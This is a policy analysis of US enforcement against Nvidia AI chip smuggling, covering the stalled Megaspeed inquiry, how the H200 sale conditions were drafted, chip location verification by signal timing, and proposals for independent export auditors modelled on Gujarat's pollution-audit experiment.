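Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also began asking about the case in 2025. After he learned that Jensen Huang had met with Alice Huang about the Singapore investigation, he understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days. Shortly afterwards he called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about what he described as a "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony.

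In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents on the case and wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. A Commerce official told The New York Times that the agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the newspaper's account. Teter's testimony supports part of that account. He confirmed that he had asked about the investigation, and said the officials replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information.

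Weeks after Teter's call to Kessler, the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). They were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. By 11 November 2026, Commerce had not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or on what authority.

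The investigators' work then came to a "sudden halt" late in 2025, according to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause and later took over the case. Some officials thought Nvidia's contact with the agents had breached procedure and could taint the case.

### Two accounts that can both be true

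Commerce and Justice gave a simpler account on 17 November 2026, saying that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. They also said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in press reports, but they didn't identify any errors or mention Teter's emails, the instruction about contact with Nvidia, or the pause. Their account and the Times' can therefore both be true about the order of events, but the reason the case moved remains in dispute.

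The reason may have been routine. Prosecutors often take the lead once a case could become criminal, and if two teams interview the same witnesses, defence lawyers can exploit conflicts between the statements. Or Justice may have feared that Nvidia's emails had tainted the case, in which case the contact would have disrupted the investigation even if nobody at Commerce did Nvidia a favour. Senior officials may also have wanted to protect Nvidia. The sequence of events fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

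The instruction to go through Kessler is just as ambiguous. A single point of contact can stop a company from lobbying individual agents, but it also lets a political appointee decide what those agents may ask. A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and a Commerce official denied that Kessler had told the agents to pass what they knew to the company. Nvidia says Teter was offering information, asking about the rules and trying to help stop illegal shipments.

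Teter's contact with the agents was risky even if his motives were good. He had just spoken to the suspect company's chief executive and its lawyer, so anything he learned from the agents could have reached them. Nobody has shown that it did, and the agents seem to have refused to tell him anything, which is reassuring.

The indictment of 8 December 2026 accuses a Chinese businessman of diverting servers partly on Megaspeed's behalf. This weakens the suspicion that moving the case ended it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that his department had been investigating the alleged violations for over a year, according to the Justice Department, which is consistent with a transfer in 2025. But the indictment can't show whether investigators lost time or evidence because of the pause.

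Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Prosecutors may have had to protect a secret investigation. But American agents need Singapore's consent to inspect companies there, so poor cooperation could make the next inspection harder to arrange.

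### Did other cases stall?

Commerce investigators began taking smuggling cases to the FBI out of frustration with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, according to insiders cited in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China virtually stopped in 2025, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former staff had already complained of "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence.

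If this is true, it is a more serious problem than anything Teter did, because it would affect cases in which no company intervened. But former employees may hold grudges, and an agent who spent months on a case can't always tell whether a superior stopped it because it was weak or because it was inconvenient.

BIS says its enforcement is at an all-time high, and the joint statement cited an eighteen-fold rise in penalties. Little of that money came from AI chip cases, so the 17 smuggling defendants are better evidence, especially since three of the six cases became public between August and December 2025. But any cases that frustrated agents took to the FBI could have added to the number of defendants.

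Members of the administration have suggested that Commerce was slow to act on Megaspeed. The Treasury had pushed to blacklist the company, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "Commerce has the pen". President Trump defended Lutnick but said "he might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. A delay could have a good reason, such as a request from prosecutors who didn't want to alert a suspect. If there was such a reason, Commerce could disclose it now that prosecutors have publicly named Megaspeed in an indictment.

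### What Blanche's assurances are worth

American officials suspect Alice Huang of working with Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang disputes. In November 2026, Blanche told Trump and Vice President JD Vance that he had no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive posed a national security risk. Trump and Vance passed this on to Nvidia's board, which reinstated him.

Three people told Reuters that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang before it gave this assurance, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). Blanche had relied on the ongoing investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed. Two of Reuters' sources said those investigations had found no evidence that Huang was acting for Beijing or had knowingly handed over sensitive technology. Nvidia was not a target of either investigation and had cooperated.

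When asked on ABC on 6 December whether his department had evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, Blanche answered "absolutely not" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). He called Nvidia a cooperative partner and said investigators were looking into it because of the other companies it deals with.

These statements deserve some weight. Agents who read a customer's messages and sales records could well find proof that Nvidia knew about diversion. But agents investigating Megaspeed would have less reason to read Huang's own messages or ask who at Nvidia knew what, so a lack of evidence means less than it would after an investigation of Huang himself. The department may have been right not to open one, since prosecutors shouldn't investigate a man just because he is prominent, and people familiar with the intelligence officials'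 work told Reuters that the officials had found nothing to justify an investigation.

The timing is harder to defend because both customer investigations were still open. Any prosecutor who now finds evidence against Nvidia will have to contradict the attorney general and embarrass a president who pressed the board to bring Huang back. Blanche could have avoided this by declining to comment until the investigations ended, as his department usually does.

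### What Congress has uncovered

Congress has produced much of the public record. On 4 November, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Huang to attend a closed briefing. Two of the committees then questioned him and Teter under oath in early December. They released the transcript of his interview within three days, through the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Huang's testimony "not credible".

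Outlook India (2026) reports that Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has separately challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on the company. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

Members of the president's own party have pressed these questions, which is encouraging, but they began more than a year after Teter emailed the agents. Congress can compel testimony and embarrass officials, but it can't restart an investigation that an agency has dropped.

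### Who wrote the conditions for H200 sales?

Kessler's job creates a conflict regardless of what happened with Megaspeed. He oversees both the officials who license chip exports and the agents who investigate illegal exports. Months after Teter contacted him about Megaspeed, the two men were working together on the terms of H200 sales to China.

Teter testified that in early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for those sales. Teter shared them with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies suggested edits, and Teter combined their views into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented it on a call with officials from several agencies.

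The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised this by saying that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. That may be too strong, because a buyer can comment on a draft without changing it. Comparing Kessler's draft with the final conditions would show whether the buyers weakened any safeguard.

BIS had a sensible reason to consult the buyers. A requirement that they screen remote users, for example, is useless if their software can't do it. But BIS could have asked the buyers directly, or asked an engineer with no stake in the sale. Instead it let the seller collect objections from the companies the conditions were meant to restrain. Both the seller and the buyers gain from looser terms, so neither had a reason to point out that a condition was too weak.

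Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales. When the committee asked about reports that these might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. His doubt is reasonable if the only aim is to limit China's total computing power, since moving a chip between Chinese companies doesn't change the total. But BIS approves sales to named buyers on stated conditions, and those approvals do little to control who uses the chips if a buyer can pass them to a military laboratory.

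### The government's share of the money

The US government also has a financial interest in these sales. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them, he said the United States would receive 25 percent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including H200s that enter the country before they go on to China. At that rate, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold in one quarter would bring in $600 million, more than the administration has requested for BIS for a year.

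The deal to pay the Treasury for licensed chip sales to China could strengthen or weaken enforcement. The Treasury receives nothing from smuggled chips, which may also replace licensed sales, so the government gains by catching smugglers. But it has less reason to penalise Nvidia or an approved Chinese buyer, because banning either would end the payments. They are tiny compared with the federal budget, and none of the money goes to BIS agents. The administration's political stake probably matters more, because the president announced the deal himself and his appointees will want it to succeed.

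Some critics think the sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China should not have happened at all. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales. An administration that has staked its reputation on this policy has a reason not to look hard for violations of the licence terms.

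Congress could move BIS's agents out from under the official who approves sales. The Interior Department made a similar change after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Its Minerals Management Service had both collected royalties from offshore oil and policed the safety of the rigs, and the department gave these jobs to separate agencies. But BIS's licensing officers and agents need each other's information, and both would still answer to the same president.

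### Keeping advice without giving up control

Regulators have to keep talking to Nvidia because they need its engineers to explain what a chip can do and its records to trace one. Nvidia's tip about Matthew Kelly's group led to charges, and the government received it only because the company was willing to talk. A rule that made officials afraid to have such conversations would help smugglers.

A sensible rule would distinguish contacts that bring information into an investigation from contacts that seek information about it. An agent who wants serial numbers has to call Nvidia, but Nvidia's general counsel doesn't need to know how an investigation of a customer is going. Industry can advise on rules much more openly. BIS already has technical advisory committees with industry members and announces their meetings in advance, so it could have put a draft of the H200 conditions to one of them.

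Logging contacts would be the cheapest safeguard. The Federal Communications Commission requires people who lobby it in many of its proceedings to file a public summary, generally within two business days. BIS couldn't publish contacts about an open investigation without alerting suspects, but it could keep a confidential log and release it when the case ends. Each entry would give the date, the people involved and what they asked for. If the company had to keep a log too, an auditor could compare the two and spot omissions.

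BIS should also require a signed, written reason whenever an official restricts agents' contact with a company or pauses a case. With such a rule, Commerce would know who told the Megaspeed agents to go through Kessler, and prosecutors' reasons for the pause would be on file. The rule would also protect honest officials. If Kessler gave the order, he could prove he had a proper reason.

An inspector general could check these records. The Commerce Department already has one, with the power to read emails and interview staff. The Justice Department's inspector general showed what such an office can find when it reviewed the Drug Enforcement Administration's work on opioids. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, so they are a better check on an under secretary than on the White House. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice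 the law requires.

Reports to Congress would make that weakness less important. Each year BIS could report how many AI chip investigations it opened, closed, paused and sent to prosecutors, and how many subpoenas it issued. Congress could use these numbers to test the claim that dozens of cases stalled in 2025. A drop from 60 subpoenas in 2024 to five in 2025, for example, would make the former officials' complaints hard to dismiss, while little change would make them look more like ordinary disagreements about which cases were strong. BIS could give company names in confidence to the committees' senior members from both parties, so that the president's allies couldn't keep an awkward case to themselves.

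## Can chips report where they are?

Nvidia's staff and BIS's inspectors could check Megaspeed's chips only by travelling to a site and getting someone to open the crates. Location verification would let them do some of this checking remotely. A trusted computer sends a signal to a chip and uses the time it takes to reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the computer.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They advised against relying on GPS because its signals may not get through a data centre's walls and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

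### How the timing works

The trusted computers, called landmark servers, are in known locations. To check a chip in Johor, a server in Singapore sends it an unpredictable random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends back the result. The signature shows that this particular chip answered and that nobody recorded the reply in advance. The server then checks how long the exchange took.

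Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go out and come back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is therefore at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

If a signal takes 2 milliseconds to travel over fibre from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen can't reply to a server in Singapore over fibre in under 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster, but the round trip would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

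Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. They occur because the chip takes time to sign its reply and internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which might travel 11,050 kilometres even though the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't by itself show that it is far away.

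| Round trip to a server in Singapore | The chip is at most | Where it could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km away | Singapore, Johor or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km away | Anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, but also Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km away | Johor or Shenzhen |
| 80 ms | 8,000 km away | Almost anywhere in Asia |

IAPS worked through two cases using real network measurements. A chip in Tokyo would respond to a server in Osaka in about 9 milliseconds, which places it within 933 kilometres of the server and rules out China. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48 milliseconds, which places it within 4,848 kilometres. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that range, so an investigator would have to investigate further. Some connections are much slower. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and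 Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

The remedy is to put servers close to the data centres and measure repeatedly. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each server send about 20 signals and keep only the fastest reply. Several servers then combine their results and flag a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days. The outline cites research in which the typical error was under 100 kilometres, which is precise enough in most places but perhaps not near a border. Part of southern China lies within 200 kilometres of Hanoi, so a chip that replied to a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

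A chip that is where its owner says it is needs to reply quickly only once per check. BIS could therefore require one fast reply a month from each chip and leave the owner to fix a bad connection. Burga drafted a similar rule, under which officials' main concern would be smuggled chips that appear to be in the right place.

### What silence can reveal

A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the servers. But the chip then stops confirming that it is where it should be, so BIS knows where to look, as Burga points out.

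Location checks would help find chips that inspectors don't know are missing. If a company in Johor has secretly sold 4,000 of its 10,000 chips, the other 6,000 can't send the missing chips' replies, because each chip has its own key. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case couldn't have sent them either. If the buyer had needed to get a first reply from every chip within 60 days, replies from the servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-July, before either Supermicro or the Commerce Department inspected.

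The buyer could have answered that the servers were still in their boxes. Chips that are switched off can't reply, so this method can't track them through shipping or storage, and it would not have shown what was in Megaspeed's crates. Officials would need to set a deadline for the first reply and have the right to inspect when an owner misses it.

A capable adversary can also falsify the signals. Avellar and Grunewald warn that attackers could manipulate the delays or take over a landmark server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising chips by slight physical differences instead, which worked in small tests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that network timing is not sufficient on its own.

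These weaknesses matter less against a reseller in Kuala Lumpur than against a state. IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear getting caught and to make evasion harder for those that don't, because they would have to keep up the deception for every chip and could make a mistake at any time. A bigger gap for export policy may be that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

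### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, a chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this range assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each. It also reports that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers, so nobody would have to build a new network. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary.

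The upper figure comes to about $4 for each of the roughly 3 million Nvidia chips that foreign customers may buy in a year, and to about a tenth of the fiscal 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit. In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The estimates have grown since then, and they all come from IAPS, which favours the idea. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, Nvidia could pay it without much trouble.

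The calibration of the servers matters much more than their price, because following up alarms could cost more than the servers themselves. Suppose 3 million chips go to 600 data centres, and 5 percent of the sites raise an alarm that the owner can't explain. BIS would have to make 30 visits, which it could manage with its present staff. But IAPS warned that the strictest version of the test, which allows for signals travelling at the full speed of light, might fail to clear chips that are where they should be in more than half of cases. If half the sites raised alarms, BIS would have to make 300 visits, probably more than its 25 officials abroad could handle.

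### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that could help locate chips. Its December 2025 announcement described an optional service that data centre operators could install to watch for faults, overheating and wasted power. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching servers run by Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

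Nvidia has since released the service, Fleet Intelligence, for free. Huang presented it to senators as a tool against smuggling, but Nvidia's description of the released product covers inventory, health and tampering, not smuggling or the timing of replies. It is therefore hard to tell how well the service checks chips' locations.

According to the description, the software confirms a chip's identity once a day or on request. The chip signs a set of measurements with its built-in credentials, and an Nvidia service checks them. This works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. H100s and H200s can report their health but can't have their identity confirmed this way, which may be why Teter thought the software poorly suited to the H200s sold to China. The H100 prototype suggests older chips could do more, and in 2025 Nvidia was looking at options for them.

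The larger weakness is that customers can decline to install it, so TechSpot doubted that it could serve as a meaningful check. About 100,000 chips have been enrolled so far, some of them probably in the United States. That total is about 3 percent of what foreign customers may buy in one year.

When few data centres enrol, a failure to report is also nearly useless as a clue to smuggling. Suppose 20 of 1,000 data centres have sold chips to smugglers, and none of the 20 reports. If a tenth of the honest ones report, 902 sites in total don't, and only 2 percent of those have sold chips to smugglers. If 95 percent of the honest ones report, 69 sites in total don't, and 29 percent of those have sold chips to smugglers. BIS could make the same software very helpful by requiring it as a condition of export licences.

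### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster recalled that when he discussed the requirements privately with Nvidia's staff, they said "yeah, of course we can do this".

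Foster is a physicist who has designed chips, but his account would be weak evidence on its own because he is a cosponsor of the bill and Nvidia hasn't confirmed what he said. Others have said much the same, though. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had acknowledged by then that a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Google reportedly uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

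The association's objection is weakest where it calls the method "new." Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies already time signals to check which country their data is stored in. Calling the method "untested" is much fairer, because a demonstration on a few H100s is little evidence of how it would perform on a million chips whose owners might be trying to cheat.

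The two sides may also have different systems in mind. Nvidia could plausibly add a timing check within months but still be unable to promise that nobody will defeat it. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, while critics say major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documents show that the necessary key is already on the chip. If he is right, the shorter estimate is more realistic for a basic check, and the longer one applies to chips with stronger protection against tampering.

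A trial would settle much of this. Nvidia could run the check for three months on a few thousand chips in Malaysia, at sites BIS had agreed to visit, and inspectors could compare the results with what was in the racks. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any mandate, and a trial would be a more useful response to that request than more letters.

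### Backdoors and the trust of customers

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips, TechInformed reported. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia says its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

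A location check gives a landmark server a chip's identity and the time it took to reply. Burga told AI Frontiers that this "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". Critics in the United States have compared the checks to the Clipper Chip, but the comparison is technically misleading because that 1990s government proposal would have given officials access to the content of encrypted communications. Software experts quoted by The Standard also thought Nvidia could add the check without making its products less secure.

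Customers have better reason to worry about what location checks could lead to. IAPS discusses letting regulators slow down or disable chips whose location they can't verify. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and officials would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A data centre in Jakarta might accept a timing check but still fear that a later update will let Washington shut down its chips. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program so that customers can see what the program sends, and says the program can't change a chip's settings. A legal promise to keep the location check separate from any shutdown feature would reassure buyers more.

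China's objection deserves less weight, because its government benefits when American officials can't find smuggled chips. China can retaliate by blocking Nvidia's legal sales, but the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold there in one quarter is only about 2 percent of the company's quarterly revenue. Losing buyers in other countries would hurt Nvidia far more. Industry groups fear that tracking would push those buyers towards Huawei, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. Most foreign-owned buyers in Malaysia have needed an export licence since November 2026, and many would probably accept a monthly signal if it got them their chips sooner.

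### Who should run the servers?

IAPS suggested that either the manufacturers or an agency such as BIS could check the chips, and left the choice open. The physics is the same either way, but the choice determines who finds out if 4,000 chips stop responding.

Nvidia could start running the servers sooner than anyone else, because it makes the firmware and already operates a similar service. But it would then have to decide what to do about a customer whose chips had stopped responding. The knowledge standard gives it a reason to leave the results with the customer. Nvidia's announcement described the data as "customer managed", which protects buyers' privacy and could also limit what Nvidia knows.

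BIS doesn't lose a sale when it finds a diverted chip, it can subpoena the reseller the next day, and it could afford the servers. But its technology is outdated, and foreign buyers may trust an American enforcement agency with their data even less than they trust Nvidia. A check run entirely by BIS would also be exposed to the political pressure that former officials say stalled smuggling cases in 2025.

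Outside companies also want to check where chips are. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, argues for checks based on signal delays, and GeoComply sells location checks. An outside operator would have no chips to sell, but it would still depend on whoever paid it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip manufacturers write the firmware and set up the servers, while BIS periodically asks exporters or data centres to run a check. This is cheap for BIS, but it leaves the evidence on the seller's machines, and officials see only the results they ask for. Burga's draft rule is stronger because both the exporter and BIS must be able to verify that a chip hasn't moved. If both automatically received a report of every missed check, neither Nvidia nor BIS could later claim it had no warning about a customer, and BIS couldn't blame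 Nvidia for withholding one.

BIS could also rent a few servers of its own in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok. A chip can answer more than one server, so BIS could test a random sample of chips each month and compare its timings with Nvidia's. At the published price, ten servers would cost about $250,000 a year.

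## Could independent auditors do the checking?

A location check can't find chips that are switched off, and it can't show who is using the ones that respond. Someone still has to visit the data centres and read the records. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposes giving this work to private auditors accredited by BIS and paid by the industry.

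Grunewald and Fist suggested a voluntary version in 2025, in which chip companies would regularly audit their distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). The newer proposal doesn't leave the choice to the sellers.

### Who would hire the auditors?

The company that imports the chips would have to hire an accredited firm. The firm would write an audit plan, get BIS to approve it, and tell BIS if it found evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise the firm if it didn't carry out the plan. Aarne and Grunewald think the Big Four accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, or new specialist firms could do the audits.

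BIS could make audits a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who accept audits. The waiver has become more attractive since November 2026, when most foreign-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries began to need licences.

Auditors would rely mainly on random visits. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion within six months, as long as larger sites got more visits. A rough calculation supports this. If a site has a 39 percent chance of a visit each month, the chance of no visits in six months is 0.61^6, or about 5 percent. At that rate, 70 visits a month would cover about 180 sites with 5,600 chips each.

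Foreign customers may buy about 3 million Nvidia chips a year, and checking them would therefore take about 2,500 visits a year. BIS does about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods.

Aarne and Grunewald put the cost of audits at $2.5 million a year per million chips, which works out at about $3,000 a visit. That seems low, since an inspector has to fly in and test servers. But even at ten times the price, audits would cost $25 a year for a chip that sells for about $45,000. Aarne and Grunewald also estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

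At this rate, auditors would have visited Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips nine or ten times a month. When Megaspeed stopped Nvidia's staff from opening crates in October 2025, Nvidia didn't tell the government that it had blocked sales. An auditor would have had to report the refusal if BIS's rules treated refused inspections as evidence of a possible violation.

### How many chips does an auditor have to check?

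Suppose a buyer has secretly sold 5 percent of its chips. Each chip the auditor picks at random has a 95 percent chance of still being there, so the chance that a sample of 60 misses the diversion entirely is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or about 5 percent. The sample works about as well for a buyer with 100,000 chips as for one with 5,000, because what matters is the share of chips that are missing.

Frequent small audits can catch fairly small diversions. If only 1 percent of the chips are gone, a single sample of 60 will miss the diversion 55 percent of the time. But if auditors draw a new sample of 60 on each of five visits, the chance that they miss it every time falls to about 5 percent.

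The auditor also has to spread the sample across servers. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and a smuggler will usually move whole servers. An auditor who opens eight servers sees 64 chips but has made only eight random choices, and would miss the diversion 66 percent of the time. It is better to draw 60 serial numbers from the sellers' records and go to wherever each chip is supposed to be.

### What else could auditors check?

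Avellar and Grunewald would also have auditors review sellers' know-your-customer checks. The auditor would read a seller's file on a customer and decide whether the seller followed BIS's guidance or avoided finding things out. Every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year would need a report listing its owners and sites, any red flags, and how the seller resolved them. Software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records, so a seller couldn't escape an audit by leaving out a large customer.

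In such an audit of Nvidia's 2023 review of Megaspeed, the auditor could have asked why Megaspeed's ownership had just passed to an apparent shell company, but couldn't have established whether Megaspeed's answers were true. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are "self-representations", and that companies planning to divert goods won't admit it on a form.

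Video walkthroughs would let auditors check a site without travelling. An employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor chooses the route and which racks to open. The auditor can also ask the employee to hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated video. But labels are easier to check on camera than whether a server works, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly had convincing labels. One defendant in that case also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so the auditor needs to verify the identity of the person holding the camera.

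Auditors could also choose the serial numbers for random returns, in which owners have 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chips to an American embassy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending owners replacement chips from a reserve. A data centre with 10,000 chips would normally replace about 45 a year, so returning 60 for a single audit would more than double the number it had to replace that year. Random returns are therefore better for checking a whole country than a single data centre. Sixty chips drawn from all those sold to Malaysia would probably show whether 5 percent were missing, though they would identify few of the buyers responsible.

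Another kind of audit would cover Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The auditor would use a cloud company's billing and allocation records to work out how much computing power each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald described this as a tool for future limits on cloud companies, and BIS's November 2026 rule has since introduced such a limit. A customer could still spread its work across several cloud companies, so auditors would need a way to compare their findings.

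The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings for each method.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Random returns | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Audits of know-your-customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Relatively invasive |

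The paper's ratings are judgements rather than test results. "High" means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a government would struggle to evade the method. That rating may be generous for on-site inspections, given the alleged dummies in the Supermicro case. Random returns are harder to fake, but nobody has yet used them to enforce export controls.

### Would auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them?

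An auditor that reports its client to BIS will probably lose that client, and other buyers may avoid the auditor too. A smuggler would look for the most lenient firm on BIS's list. These incentives are the most serious objection to the proposal, and an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence about them.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. An auditor also had to stop auditing a plant after three years.

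*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $960, from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured the pollution after a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

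Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but 59 percent actually did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre at MIT. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some tests.

Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of reports under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

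Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

In the same project, the regulator more than doubled its own inspections at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. It cited those plants for more violations but didn't impose significantly more of its costly penalties, and the preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to the weak link between an inspection and a real penalty. The pollution estimate is too imprecise to show that private audits work better than official inspections, but it suggests BIS will gain little from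 more visits unless it acts on the findings.

### How BIS could use the lessons from Gujarat

In Gujarat's old system, as in Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, the client hired the auditor, and the regulator relied on accreditation and the threat of penalties to keep the auditor honest. Accreditation is therefore unlikely to be enough for chips. BIS should assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that every importer contributes to. At the estimated cost, importers would contribute about $2.50 per chip a year.

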